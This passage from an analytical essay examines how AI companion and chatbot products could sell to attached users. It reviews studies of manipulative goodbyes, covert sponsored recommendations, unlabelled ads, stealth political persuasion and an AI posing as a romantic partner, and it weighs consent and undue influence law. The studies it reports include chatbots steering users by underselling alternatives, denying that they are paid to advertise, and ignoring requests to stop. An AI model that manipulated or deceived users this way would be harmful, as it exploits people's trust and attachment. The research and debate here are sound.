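The line is much harder to excuse when Mara is cancelling her subscription, as in Nomi's case, because it could affect whether she pays the company that controls the character. If the character said it after the cancellation had gone through, it would be sentimental at worst.

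*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which deals with teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends that an AI never express jealousy, abandonment, neediness or distress when a user leaves. A strict reading might rule out even the friendly goodnight. That seems acceptable for teenagers, who have had less practice at ending relationships, but adults could reasonably want the choice.

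### "It's only a story"

Companies could reply that users know they are talking to software and enjoy the drama, just as people pay to be frightened by films and to cry over novels. Linky has a category for "yandere" characters, the obsessive lovers of Japanese fiction, and someone who picks one can hardly complain when it acts jealous. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that he was still deeply moved when she said she wished she could cook for him. Parmer's comparison with games supports this defence, since people who join a game give up the right to complain about the moves it allows.

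Knowing that it's fiction protects people less than this defence implies. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, tells Karpas that nearly all users realise they are talking to an AI, but that knowing this doesn't change how their brains respond. The experiments also found no extra enjoyment. But everyone in them used the same chatbot, and people who choose a jealous character may like being begged to stay.

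A better answer to the defence is that the goodbye isn't part of the story. When Mara types that she is going to bed, she is speaking for herself, and a character that grabs her arm treats her as if she were still playing. A theatre can stage a kidnapping, but its actors can't stop the audience from leaving. Role-players often agree on a word that stops the scene, but when some of the Replika reviewers told the chatbot to stop, it carried on. Money is outside the story too, because the user pays real money to make up after a lovers' quarrel, even though the quarrel may be good fiction.

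The television cliffhanger is a more respectable form of the curiosity hook. Viewers know the convention, and the next episode usually gives them an answer. A companion could do something similar by telling Mara it has a story for her that can wait until tomorrow. The company would still be using her curiosity to bring her back, but it wouldn't be keeping her up late.

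## How far conversation and warmth change what people buy

The goodbye experiments measured how long people stayed, but advertisers want to know what people buy. Researchers have begun to measure which products people choose, mostly with chatbots that people had first used only minutes earlier.

### Choosing a book

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and fetched books in batches of five.

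The researchers' software randomly chose one book in five to treat as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the others, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20 percent of the time. Any rate well above that must come from the promotion.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after being told |
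|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points, not significant |
| Chatbot, shown first and described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

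Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to how often people picked sponsored books, and the 4.4-point gap could be chance. People picked them much more often when the chatbot was told to sell. If people who weren't swayed picked sponsored books 20 percent of the time, the openly persuasive chatbot swayed about half of its users and the subtle one about a quarter. So a company can let people shop through a chatbot without steering them very much. The five models were about equally persuasive once told to sell, although models differ a good deal in how readily they favour a sponsor when a company merely suggests it.

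The chatbots promoted the sponsored books partly by underselling the others. When told only to persuade, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added more caveats about the alternatives or described them flatly. Lavish praise wasn't linked to people's choices, probably because nearly every sponsored book received it. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics, but they suggest that Mara's companion could sell her one pair of boots by being lukewarm about four others. Everything it said about the sponsored pair might be true, and she wouldn't learn from a label on that pair why the others sounded dull.

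When the chatbot was told to persuade and no label was shown, only 22 percent of people reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80 percent of the books they named as promoted. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

People who saw the labels chose sponsored books less often, by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels modelled on those in online shops are not enough. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The labelled version was tested in a second experiment two weeks after the first, so people were not randomly assigned to see labels or not. The samples were also small enough that the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. Even so, more than half of the people who received an explicit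 warning chose a sponsored book.

### Did people want the books they chose?

After choosing, each person could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had convinced people, because those who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money.

This seems too favorable to the chatbots. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of people in every group gave theirs up for a dollar, so most of them can't have cared much about their choice, whatever had influenced it. The result does count against the more alarming possibility that the chatbots pushed people into choosing books they disliked.

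The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points. Salvi and colleagues call this modest, but only about a third of people had kept their book before this, so on balance roughly one in seven of them gave it up, although the books themselves hadn't changed. This is some evidence against the argument that a company can hide a fee from Mara because the fee makes no difference to her. But it isn't clear how much of the reaction was to the sponsorship itself. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so some may have been reacting to learning that they had been in a study of manipulation.

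The study took about 11 minutes, nobody spent their own money, and the researchers asked people not to look the books up elsewhere. A shopper spending $150 on boots would probably check a few reviews. Being steered also did people little harm because the sponsors were chosen at random. In a real market, the maker of a mediocre boot may have the most to gain from paying for recommendations. Most importantly for companions, nobody in the study had any history with the chatbot, so it couldn't measure what a year of confiding would add.

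### Ads that look like advice

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied ads in more ordinary chatbot use. They gave 179 people about half an hour of tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. About a third used a chatbot without ads. The others used one that worked products into its answers, and half of them also saw a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an ad.

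About half of the people with the link never noticed it, and only three or four clicked it. Depending on the group, between 67 and 88 percent of those who received ads noticed that the chatbot mentioned products or brands, but fewer realised these were advertising. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy.

With GPT-4o, the better of the two models tested, people rated answers containing unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Some mistook the product links for references, which made the advice look better researched. Ratings were lower when the ads carried the link. Once the survey mentioned advertising, many participants called the practice manipulative or intrusive.

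People who suspected an ad usually asked the chatbot about it instead of clicking the link. About 18 did, including one who wrote, "what? are you advertising products to me?" Another complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Mara would probably ask her companion too, and would have little reason to doubt a friendly denial.

This study measured opinions more than behaviour, and only seven people clicked on any link in the chatbot's answers. Each group had about 30 people, too few to detect small differences. The chatbot also advertised whenever it could, almost eight times per conversation. Someone who saw only one ad a week might find it even harder to spot.

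### What warmth adds

Companions are warm as well as talkative, and their warmth might make their recommendations more persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested this on 407 people in Britain in *Personalized to Persuade*. Participants read about an invented city threatened by floods. Experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new barrier system, and an AI assistant then argued that the experts were exaggerating those risks.

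The assistant used the same arguments with everyone but varied its manner. With one group it was warm, greeting people, praising their questions and using emojis. With a second it was personal, explaining its points with analogies from people's work or hobbies. A third group got both styles and a fourth got neither.

Neither warmth nor personal context had a significant effect on trust. The plain assistant was the most persuasive, though the one that was both warm and personal did roughly as well. The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about seven points out of 100 more than an assistant that was only warm or only personal. The assistant's manner made no detectable difference to decisions. In every group, 54 to 60 percent of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

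These results don't establish that warmth puts people off, because the warm and personal answers also differed in length and readability. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the separate effects of warmth and personal context were no longer significant. Participants rated even the neutral assistant as fairly warm, at 4.5 out of 7, so the experiment didn't compare a warm assistant with a cold one. A stranger's compliments about a flood budget are also very different from the attention of a companion that remembers a bad week at work. The experiment shows that a cheerful manner doesn't automatically persuade people, but it provides little evidence about affection.

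Yazan and colleagues found that people who thought the assistant competent moved further towards its view, while those who trusted it emotionally moved less. They measured trust after the decision, so they can't tell whether trust affected how far people moved or the reverse. If the same pattern held for companions, fondness might not help much in selling boots, where expertise matters. It could still help sell an upgrade to the relationship, because the relationship is what the user is fond of.

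The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues was closer to real companion use, although it measured feelings and habits rather than purchases. Its measure of reliance included whether people acted on the AI's advice. Warmer models raised reliance only slightly, but discussing personal matters instead of British policy raised it by 8.6 points out of 100. This gap grew from about seven points in the first week to ten in the fourth. Confiding may therefore matter more than warmth, but part of the gap arises because personal conversations produce more advice that people can act on than policy conversations do.

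### A week with a partner people took for human

One small study tested whether trust built over several days leads people to do what an AI asks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether AI could take over the work of romance scammers. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners. They believed both were people, but one was an AI.

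At the end of the week, the volunteers reported significantly more trust in the AI partner than in the human one overall, most clearly in emotional trust. Each partner also asked them to install a harmless app. Ten people (46 percent) agreed when the AI asked, and four (18 percent) agreed when the human did. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, so the apps may explain some of the gap. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, and a real friend might have done much better.

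The concealed identity limits the comparison more than the small numbers do. The volunteers thought another person was giving up time for them every day, which is evidence of goodwill. Mara knows that her companion is software and has time for everyone. She might discount its kindness for that reason, or she might respond to it anyway. The study can't show which, because no group knew that its partner was an AI, whereas the debate about companions concerns machines that people know to be machines. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than paying for something.

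### Do people resist once they notice?

Erickson based the warning about unnoticed ads on the persuasion knowledge model, which the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In their model, people learn over their lives how sellers and others try to persuade them, and a tactic means something different to them once they recognise it. A shop assistant's remark that a coat suits you is pleasant until you notice that he says it to everyone, after which you hear it as part of the sale. You can discount it, argue with it or buy the coat anyway because you like it. Researchers often use the model to predict resistance, but it also allows for people who recognise a tactic and go along with it.

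The best evidence for resistance in conversations with AI comes from politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their support by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no difference to the effect, presumably because at least 98 percent of every group already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive purpose. This cut the effect to 6.3 points and led people to argue back more. The chatbot behaved the same way in every group, so the difference came from what people knew about it.

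The book experiments fit the model less neatly. As it would predict, most people didn't recognise the steering and many followed it. But the warning and labels should then have produced more resistance than they did. One possible reason is that "Sponsored" describes only the product, not how the chatbot will talk about it or its rivals. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the advice. The other possibility is that people understood and didn't mind. Someone who wants a decent thriller has less reason to resist persuasion than someone with a firm view on taxation, and may be happy with a sponsored book. The labelled group's low detection score doesn't show which explanation is right, because some people may not count openly declared promotion as bias.

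*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites earlier studies in which disclosure changed people's opinion of AI-generated content more readily than it changed what they selected or shared. The two advertising studies show a similar pattern. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the "Sponsored" link was associated with lower trust, while in the book experiments labels did little to change choices. A company that tracked only its sales might not notice how much goodwill it was losing through labelled ads. These results don't settle whether labels make consent valid, since someone can understand a label and still buy.

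The subtle chatbot sold considerably less than the open one, even though hiding the pitch should make it more effective if recognition causes resistance. Much of the gap arose because, to stay subtle, the chatbot had to say less in favour of the sponsored books and be fairer to the others. At least within a single conversation, it seems hard to make a pitch both hidden and forceful. A company that expected years of conversations with each user might still prefer the subtle approach.

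For companions, the model could support either side. Mara may not recognise a recommendation in an evening chat as selling. But if she did, she might see the whole relationship differently, as well as the recommendation. Even in the political experiment, where people had known the chatbot for only a few minutes, those who read its instructions rated it about five points colder. A campaign can tolerate that, but a companion company would be damaging the relationship it sells.

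### What happens over weeks

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, give a reason to doubt that results from single conversations carry over to daily life. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups for another eight. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation on the same subject moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

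The covert arguments had little chance to work because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it. Even among those who did, the effect was small, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. People also seemed to notice something, since they rated this chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

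This should lower estimates of what a companion could achieve by dropping brand names into conversations about other things. It matters less when the user has asked for advice. Everyone in the book experiments had come to choose a book, so every conversation offered a chance to recommend one, and Mara offers the same chance when she asks which boots to buy. Selling also doesn't need as lasting an effect as political persuasion, which has to hold until election day. A recommendation only has to work once, when someone with no strong preference is ready to pay.

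Users need feedback to learn over time whether a companion gives good advice, according to Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their experiments, people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21 percent. Without feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, no less often than the one that was always right, at 38 percent. People began with a good deal of trust, and it fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

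A companion's user gets some feedback on the products it recommends, since boots that don't fit will soon hurt, but almost none on whether another pair would have been better or cheaper. If the sponsored boots are merely adequate, her experience with them will lead her to trust the companion more, even though it chose them for the fee.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have studied lasting attachment and real purchases together. The book experiments involved purchases of a sort but no relationship, while participants in the month-long trial had something like a relationship but weren't buying anything. Marketing researchers may have come closer in work that AI researchers rarely cite, but for now the claim that people buy more from a companion because they are attached to it is a reasonable guess.

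An experiment to test it would have to separate two advantages that a companion has over a stranger. It knows more about the user, and she may trust it more. Researchers could give people a companion with a memory for three months and then offer each of them $100 to spend on something they needed or to keep. As in the book experiments, one product in five would be sponsored at random. Four groups would then get their recommendations in different ways:

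| | Adviser knows the user's history | Adviser knows only what she asks for |
|---|---|---|
| **Her own companion** | Relationship and information | Relationship alone |
| **An unfamiliar chatbot** | Information alone | Neither |

If a user bought more sponsored products from her own companion than from an unfamiliar chatbot given the same facts about her, the relationship itself would account for some of the sales. If she bought equally from both, and more than from a chatbot with no information about her, the extra sales would come from what she had disclosed. All three would need to make the same pitch, because otherwise the companion might sell more simply by arguing better.

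Hwang and colleagues found that a new chatbot can soon seem much like a user's own companion, so the unfamiliar chatbot should appear only once, for the purchase. To compare the companion with no AI at all, researchers could add a group that plays word games instead. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with Replika or play such games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Researchers should also record what people returned after a month and whether they would buy the same things again once they knew about the sponsor, which would reveal more than offering them a dollar.

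Salvi and colleagues calculated that they needed about 400 people per group to detect a difference of ten points. With four groups, the experiment would need about 1,600 people, plus extra recruits to replace those who drop out over the three months. It would be expensive but not unusually large, as Velez and colleagues had nearly twice as many participants.

The ethical problem is harder, because the researchers would be encouraging attachment to see whether it could be exploited. They could limit the harm by using only decent products, refunding anyone who regretted a purchase and excluding people in distress. They would also have to tell participants beforehand that some recommendations might be sponsored, which would make them warier than ordinary users and probably shrink the effect.

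A companion company could learn much of this by randomly varying whether its customers get an offer from the character or in a banner beside the chat, then comparing sales. Outsiders don't have that data, so the companies could know how well affection sells products long before anyone else.

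## Whether users can consent to being sold to by a companion

A company could answer many of the objections so far by pointing out that Mara agreed. She accepted the terms when she signed up, kept coming back for a year, and bought the boots herself. Consent often does make acceptable what would otherwise be wrong. A dentist who drills your tooth, for example, would be committing assault if you hadn't agreed to it.

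*Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty 2013) defines valid consent as the consent someone must have to avoid violating another person's rights. In medical ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, understands what she is agreeing to, and agrees voluntarily, which requires that she be free to refuse.

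Consenting to buy boots is different from consenting to how the company sells them. The company uses a confidant's voice, and perhaps what Mara has confided, to influence what she buys. She can agree to the purchase without agreeing to this, just as a patient can agree to an operation without agreeing to let students watch.

### The first day, the later months and the offer

On the first day, Mara can easily refuse, because she has no history with the character and would lose nothing by deleting the app. Unless she downloaded it in a crisis, there is no reason to doubt her capacity to consent. But she doesn't understand enough about what she is agreeing to. People consent to an act under a particular description, and "we may work with commercial partners" describes very little. Even if she read that sentence carefully, she couldn't know what she would confide over the next year or how much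 the character would come to matter to her.

Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough for valid consent. If a patient ignores a simple explanation she could have followed, it seems harsh to blame the doctor for her uninformed choice. This is a good defence of short, clear terms. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that doctors and researchers who discover that someone has misunderstood a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again. Millum and Bromwich report in *Informed Consent* that participants in clinical research often have a poor grasp of its risks, or of the fact that the treatment is experimental. A companion company can spot a misunderstanding more easily than most researchers can, because it can check its records to see whether Mara thanks the companion for its impartial advice.

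In the later months, the company doesn't ask Mara for consent and treats her continued use as agreement. She now knows what the companion is like, but she may have grown attached to it, which makes her less free to leave. Developers design some of that closeness. Chen and Hiniker mention Nika AI, an app whose companions write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges.

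The software changes too. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda* (2026) notes that a company can suddenly put a companion's affectionate behaviour behind a paywall. Someone who joined Character.AI when it opened in 2022 could use it for almost three years before seeing any ads.

Mara could end her consent by telling the company she had changed her mind, however often she had repeated it before. She hasn't done so, but her consent never covered the new situation. Dougherty argues that our permissions have limits we don't spell out. Someone who sets out to buy a puppy doesn't intend to buy one with rabies, even if rabies never crosses her mind. Similarly, Mara may have let a new app suggest products without meaning to let a confidant do so after a year of hearing about her worst weeks.

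Consent can lapse when people and relationships change without making marriage impossible, because a marriage vow is a promise, which gives the other person a claim. Consent only gives permission, which people can usually withdraw, as a customer can tell a hairdresser to stop halfway through. Some changes, such as a new voice for the character, probably don't require fresh consent. A change does require it if Mara would have refused on the first day had someone described it to her.

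The company can ask for consent again when the companion makes its offer, and an informed yes then could be valid even if the original terms were worthless. Mara can see the boots and the price, though she may not know who profits, and on some evenings she may be too upset to think clearly. She may also find it hard to say no if she feels responsible for the companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that leaving is hard both because the user feels this responsibility and because the user loses a source of comfort. The paper is about ending a conversation, but turning down a companion's advice might feel a little similar.

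### Deception about a deal-breaker

Dougherty's paper is about people who lie to get sex, and one of its main arguments begins with an analogy. Aisha wants to leave her Chihuahua in a friend's flat. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him her dog is a Great Dane, and he gives her the key. Although he agreed to admit a dog, he didn't agree to admit a Chihuahua, so Aisha has in effect trespassed. Dougherty concludes that deception invalidates consent when it conceals a deal-breaker, meaning a feature that would make the person unwilling to go ahead, all things considered, and not just one the person would dislike.

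In version 3 of the boots example, where the company hides the boot maker's payment, Mara alone determines whether the fee is a deal-breaker. If she would have bought the boots anyway, hiding the fee doesn't invalidate the purchase, but the company doesn't know whether she would have. Dougherty considers a version of Aisha's case in which she isn't sure how her friend feels about Chihuahuas and lies in case he objects. She can't reasonably assume that he has consented, and a company that hides a fee in case its users would mind can't reasonably assume that they have.

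The company might reply that everyone now expects hidden sponsors. Dougherty answers that a fraud doesn't become consensual by being common if it still deceives the victim. This partly addresses the worry that companies could escape criticism by lowering people's expectations.

But the deal-breaker test seems too demanding for shopping. In the case that troubles Dougherty most, Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney didn't validly consent, and says Candace's ignorance excuses her. By the same reasoning, Mara doesn't validly consent to buy boots from an honest shop if neither she nor the shop knows some fact about the factory's owner that would have put her off. Most people would say she did consent and was unlucky.

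*Consent and Deception*, a reply to Dougherty, argues that deception need not seriously undermine consent, in sex or elsewhere. *Not What I Agreed To* allows people to keep some things private even when they are deal-breakers, and asks instead what the deceived person agreed to. That question suits version 3 better, because Mara can agree to buy the boots without agreeing to be sold to. She asked for advice, and the company gave her a paid recommendation that looked like advice.

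A hidden purpose can matter a great deal in a relationship. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* describes the real case of Ana Margarita Martinez, who believed Juan Pablo Roque was a fellow Cuban dissident when she married him in Florida. He was a spy Cuba had sent to infiltrate the dissidents, and after he disappeared she sued the Cuban government. An undisclosed commission on boots is trivial by comparison, but it also involves someone using a relationship for a purpose the other person doesn't know about.

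### Does one-sided trust undermine consent?

A more general argument would apply even if the company deceived nobody:

1. Consent is valid only if the person can judge the offer for herself and refuse it.
2. People who trust an adviser deeply, and get no comparable trust in return, tend to accept its advice without judging it and find it hard to refuse.
3. Mara trusts her companion in this way.
4. So she can't validly consent to what it sells her.

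The argument relies too heavily on what people tend to do as evidence of what they are able to do. Most patients can't check a surgeon's diagnosis, and they trust her far more than she needs to trust them. If this invalidated their consent, hardly anyone could give valid consent to an operation. Trusting an expert can also be a sensible decision. Mara trusts her companion deeply, but many users have weaker bonds with theirs.

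The argument leaves out what the trusted party stands to gain. We would worry more about the patient's consent if the surgeon secretly owned the company that made the implant. A better version is that one-sided trust puts consent in doubt when the trusted party profits from the transaction. This supports the weaker conclusion that we shouldn't take Mara's agreement at face value until the company shows that she made up her own mind. English courts have reasoned in a similar way for about two centuries.

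### Undue influence

English law lets people escape a transaction obtained through undue influence. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords decided eight cases in which wives had used their share of the family home to secure their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls explained how a court can presume undue influence without direct evidence of pressure. The claimant must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then produce evidence that it didn't abuse its influence.

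The law presumes influence in some relationships, including parent and child or doctor and patient. It doesn't presume influence between husbands and wives, since a wife giving her husband a large benefit out of affection isn't strange. For other relationships, the court asks how much trust there actually was.

Mara could probably show that she trusted her companion, but buying a pair of boots hardly calls for an explanation. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to suspect undue influence whenever a child gives a parent a birthday present. A user who had spent her savings on upgrades would have a more plausible claim. Even then, the doctrine would apply only by analogy, because it developed for dealings between people, and a user may trust the character without thinking about the company at all.

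The quality of the boots is not a complete defence for the company. The House of Lords confirmed that a transaction need not be bad for the claimant, although people rarely dispute transactions that weren't bad for them.

The doctrine also covers third parties. The banks in these cases hadn't pressured the wives, but they stood to gain from the husbands' influence, as the boot maker gains from the companion's. A bank that can see a risk of undue influence must take steps to make sure the wife understands what she is signing.

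The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) decided when that duty arises if a loan is partly for a couple and partly for one of them. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable but financially independent when she met a man who persuaded her to exchange her home and savings for a house he was building. The couple later took out a £384,000 mortgage, and the bank expected £39,500 of it to go towards his car loan and credit card. The lower courts saw the mortgage as joint borrowing, so they thought the bank had no reason to check on her. The Supreme Court held instead that a lender must take protective steps if more than a trivial part of such a loan pays off one partner's debts.

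The court wanted a clear rule so that lenders wouldn't have to judge the risk in each relationship. A similar rule would make sense for companions, because a company may struggle to tell how attached a particular user is but knows when it is collecting a fee.

The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the person had independent advice. In the mortgage cases, a solicitor should meet the wife without her husband, explain in plain language what she could lose, and tell her that the decision is hers. The solicitor doesn't have to approve of the transaction. Independent advice isn't conclusive, because someone can fully understand a transaction and still be under another person's influence. The advice can also be a formality, and Lord Nicholls found its poor quality the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals.

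A user buying boots could get independent advice from a friend who hikes or a review site that earns nothing from the sale. A second AI system might also do, if a different company ran it and it took no commission, but another character in the same app would not. Some of the users who most need independent advice have nobody to ask, which is why they talk to a companion. For large purchases, the company that runs the companion would have to help them find someone.

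### What disclosure repairs

Telling Mara about the fee improves her understanding but not her capacity, and it may make her less free to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments with 1,170 people, half of them advisers and half choosers. Each chooser picked one of two lotteries after getting advice from a stranger. In the first experiment, one lottery was clearly better, and 98 percent of people preferred it in a pre-test, but most advisers won something only if the chooser picked the worse one. Some of these advisers had to disclose this in writing, and others had to keep quiet about it. The table shows how many choosers picked the worse lottery.

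| Experiment | Interest kept quiet | Adviser disclosed it | Researchers disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small prizes | 42% | 76% | – |
| 2. Larger prizes | 30% | 75% | – |
| 3. Adviser or researchers disclose | – | 75% | 53% |
| 4. As above, varying what the adviser knew | – | 77% | 60% if the adviser knew about the disclosure, 43% if not |
| 5a. Chooser decides alone | 12% | 42% | – |
| 5b. Chooser decides in front of the adviser, then reconsiders alone | 21% | 71%, falling to 41% | – |
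| 6. Adviser knows about a prize that the chooser doesn't | 55% | 82% | – |

Disclosure made choosers trust the advice less but follow it more. They said they wanted to help the adviser and felt uncomfortable refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the adviser's disclosure works like a request for money. Many choosers switched to the better lottery once the adviser had left, so they don't seem to have been acting out of simple generosity.

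*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found another source of pressure in four further experiments. After an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people worry that refusing the advice will look like an accusation. Disclosure can also make advisers more persuasive because they seem more expert. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found this with a blogger, though the effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

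These experiments didn't involve companions. In the lottery experiments, the choosers met a human stranger and had little to lose, and many people may feel no need to please software. But a user who feels responsible for her companion might hear "I earn a commission if you buy these" as a plea. The findings suggest some precautions. The company could disclose the fee in its own name, outside the character's messages. It could also keep the character from learning whether Mara bought anything, and let her buy the boots the next day from a page outside the chat. Even then, she might not take the fee into account, since "Sponsored" labels had only a small effect in the book experiments.

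### An informed adult may prefer the ads

Suppose Rosa lives on a small pension and knows exactly how the company behind her AI companion makes money. She would rather hear an occasional pitch for boots than pay about $120 a year for a subscription. She finds some of the suggestions useful and ignores the rest. People have always had friendships like this, such as with an insurance broker who they know would like to sell them a policy. A critic who tells Rosa that the company is manipulating her implies that she doesn't know what she wants.

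English judges have taken this kind of insult seriously. Lord Nicholls thought that many wives would be "understandably outraged" by the questions a solicitor would have to ask to rule out undue influence. He also held that a wife may choose, for her own reasons, to enter a financially unwise transaction. Dougherty's account supports Rosa too, because it lets people decide which features matter to them, and sponsorship doesn't put her off. To set her consent aside, a critic would also need a theory of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation undermines consent but agree much less about which influences are manipulative.

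The objection succeeds in Rosa's case. She validly consents to the ads, and anyone who wanted to take her companion away for her own good would be treating her like a child. But she can make this choice only because she knows about the sponsors, so her example can't excuse a company that hides them. Her consent to ads also doesn't automatically extend to other sales tactics, such as timing an offer for her worst evening.

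It also matters that Rosa chose the ads at the start. If the company had introduced them after a year, and she could avoid them only by paying money she didn't have or giving up the character, her acceptance would be much weaker evidence of what she wanted. A company that thinks most of its users are like Rosa can find out by asking them plainly before they become attached.

### Being glad afterwards

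Suppose the company tells Mara about the fee a month later, and she doesn't mind because she loves the boots. On Dougherty's account, she consented only if she would "still be happy to go along with it" knowing every feature of what was happening. Her reaction is some evidence that the fee wasn't a deal-breaker, but weaker evidence of what she would have said beforehand, because she has now worn the boots in and may not want to think badly of a companion she talks to every night.

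People can also be content with choices they made under pressure. In three of Sah and colleagues' experiments (the second, fifth and sixth), disclosure led many more people to pick the worse lottery, but they were not significantly less pleased with their choice.

Sincerely approving of something afterwards isn't the same as permitting it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that language models will one day reliably predict which patients would be glad to have had a treatment they are refusing. Many people would still want doctors to respect the refusal. A company might predict from its sales data that most users won't mind a hidden fee, but whether to pay it would still be the users' decision.

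Mara can forgive the company and agree to sponsored recommendations from now on, but neither would mean she had consented to the first one.

### Minors and people in acute distress

Many legal systems presume that adults can make their own medical decisions, and extend this to some children who meet certain criteria, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-making capacity* (2011). Capacity depends on the decision. A fifteen-year-old can choose between two pairs of boots, but recognising that a trusted companion has a financial motive is harder. Erickson suggests that children, older adults and people in acute distress may be less able to spot such conflicts of interest.

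Nearly three-quarters of teenagers have tried an AI companion, according to a figure cited by De Freitas. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), the working paper on how companions respond to goodbyes, says that adolescents' stage of development may make them more vulnerable to emotional influence, but its experiments tested only adults. Teenagers may also find it hard to refuse in practice. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* told a companion to stop, and it replied that it would continue. The study warns that such replies could teach teenagers to see consent as negotiable.

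A parent can agree to a monthly price for a minor's companion but usually won't see the conversations in which it makes its offers. A company therefore shouldn't treat a parent's agreement, any more than a minor's, as valid consent to let a companion sell to the minor.

Distress is harder to judge because it comes and goes, and it doesn't always remove capacity. Bereaved people arrange funerals. Refusing takes less capacity than agreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a "no" to medical treatment often counts even when the patient couldn't have given an informed "yes". If Mara says at one in the morning that she doesn't want to hear about boots, the company should accept it, but if she says she wants to buy them, it has good reason to wait until she is calmer.

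A user might agree, while calm, to receive offers on her bad evenings. That could give the company permission to send them, but it wouldn't show that she was fit to judge a particular offer when it came. She would also seem to have little reason to agree if the company told her that it wanted those evenings because she would be readier to buy.

### When consent to version 2 would be valid

In version 2, a clear label tells Mara that the maker pays for the recommendation. Her consent, both to the purchase and to the selling, would be valid if:

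- She is an adult and isn't in acute distress when she decides.
- She understands that the maker pays for the recommendation, and whether the payment affects which boots the companion names.
- The company tells her this in its own name, before she decides, and doesn't have the character ask for her help.
- The recommendation draws only on her question and the sort of thing she would tell a shop, unless she has separately agreed to the use of anything more private.
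- She can say no without the character reacting or the service getting worse, and she has time to compare other boots.
- The company asks her again if it changes the sponsorship, the companion or its use of her memories in a way she might reasonably refuse.

The user doesn't have to study the contract between the company and the boot maker, and she may decide that comparing boots isn't worth her time. For a purchase that would use up much of her savings, she should also have advice from someone who gains nothing from the sale.

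## Rules for keeping comfort and selling apart

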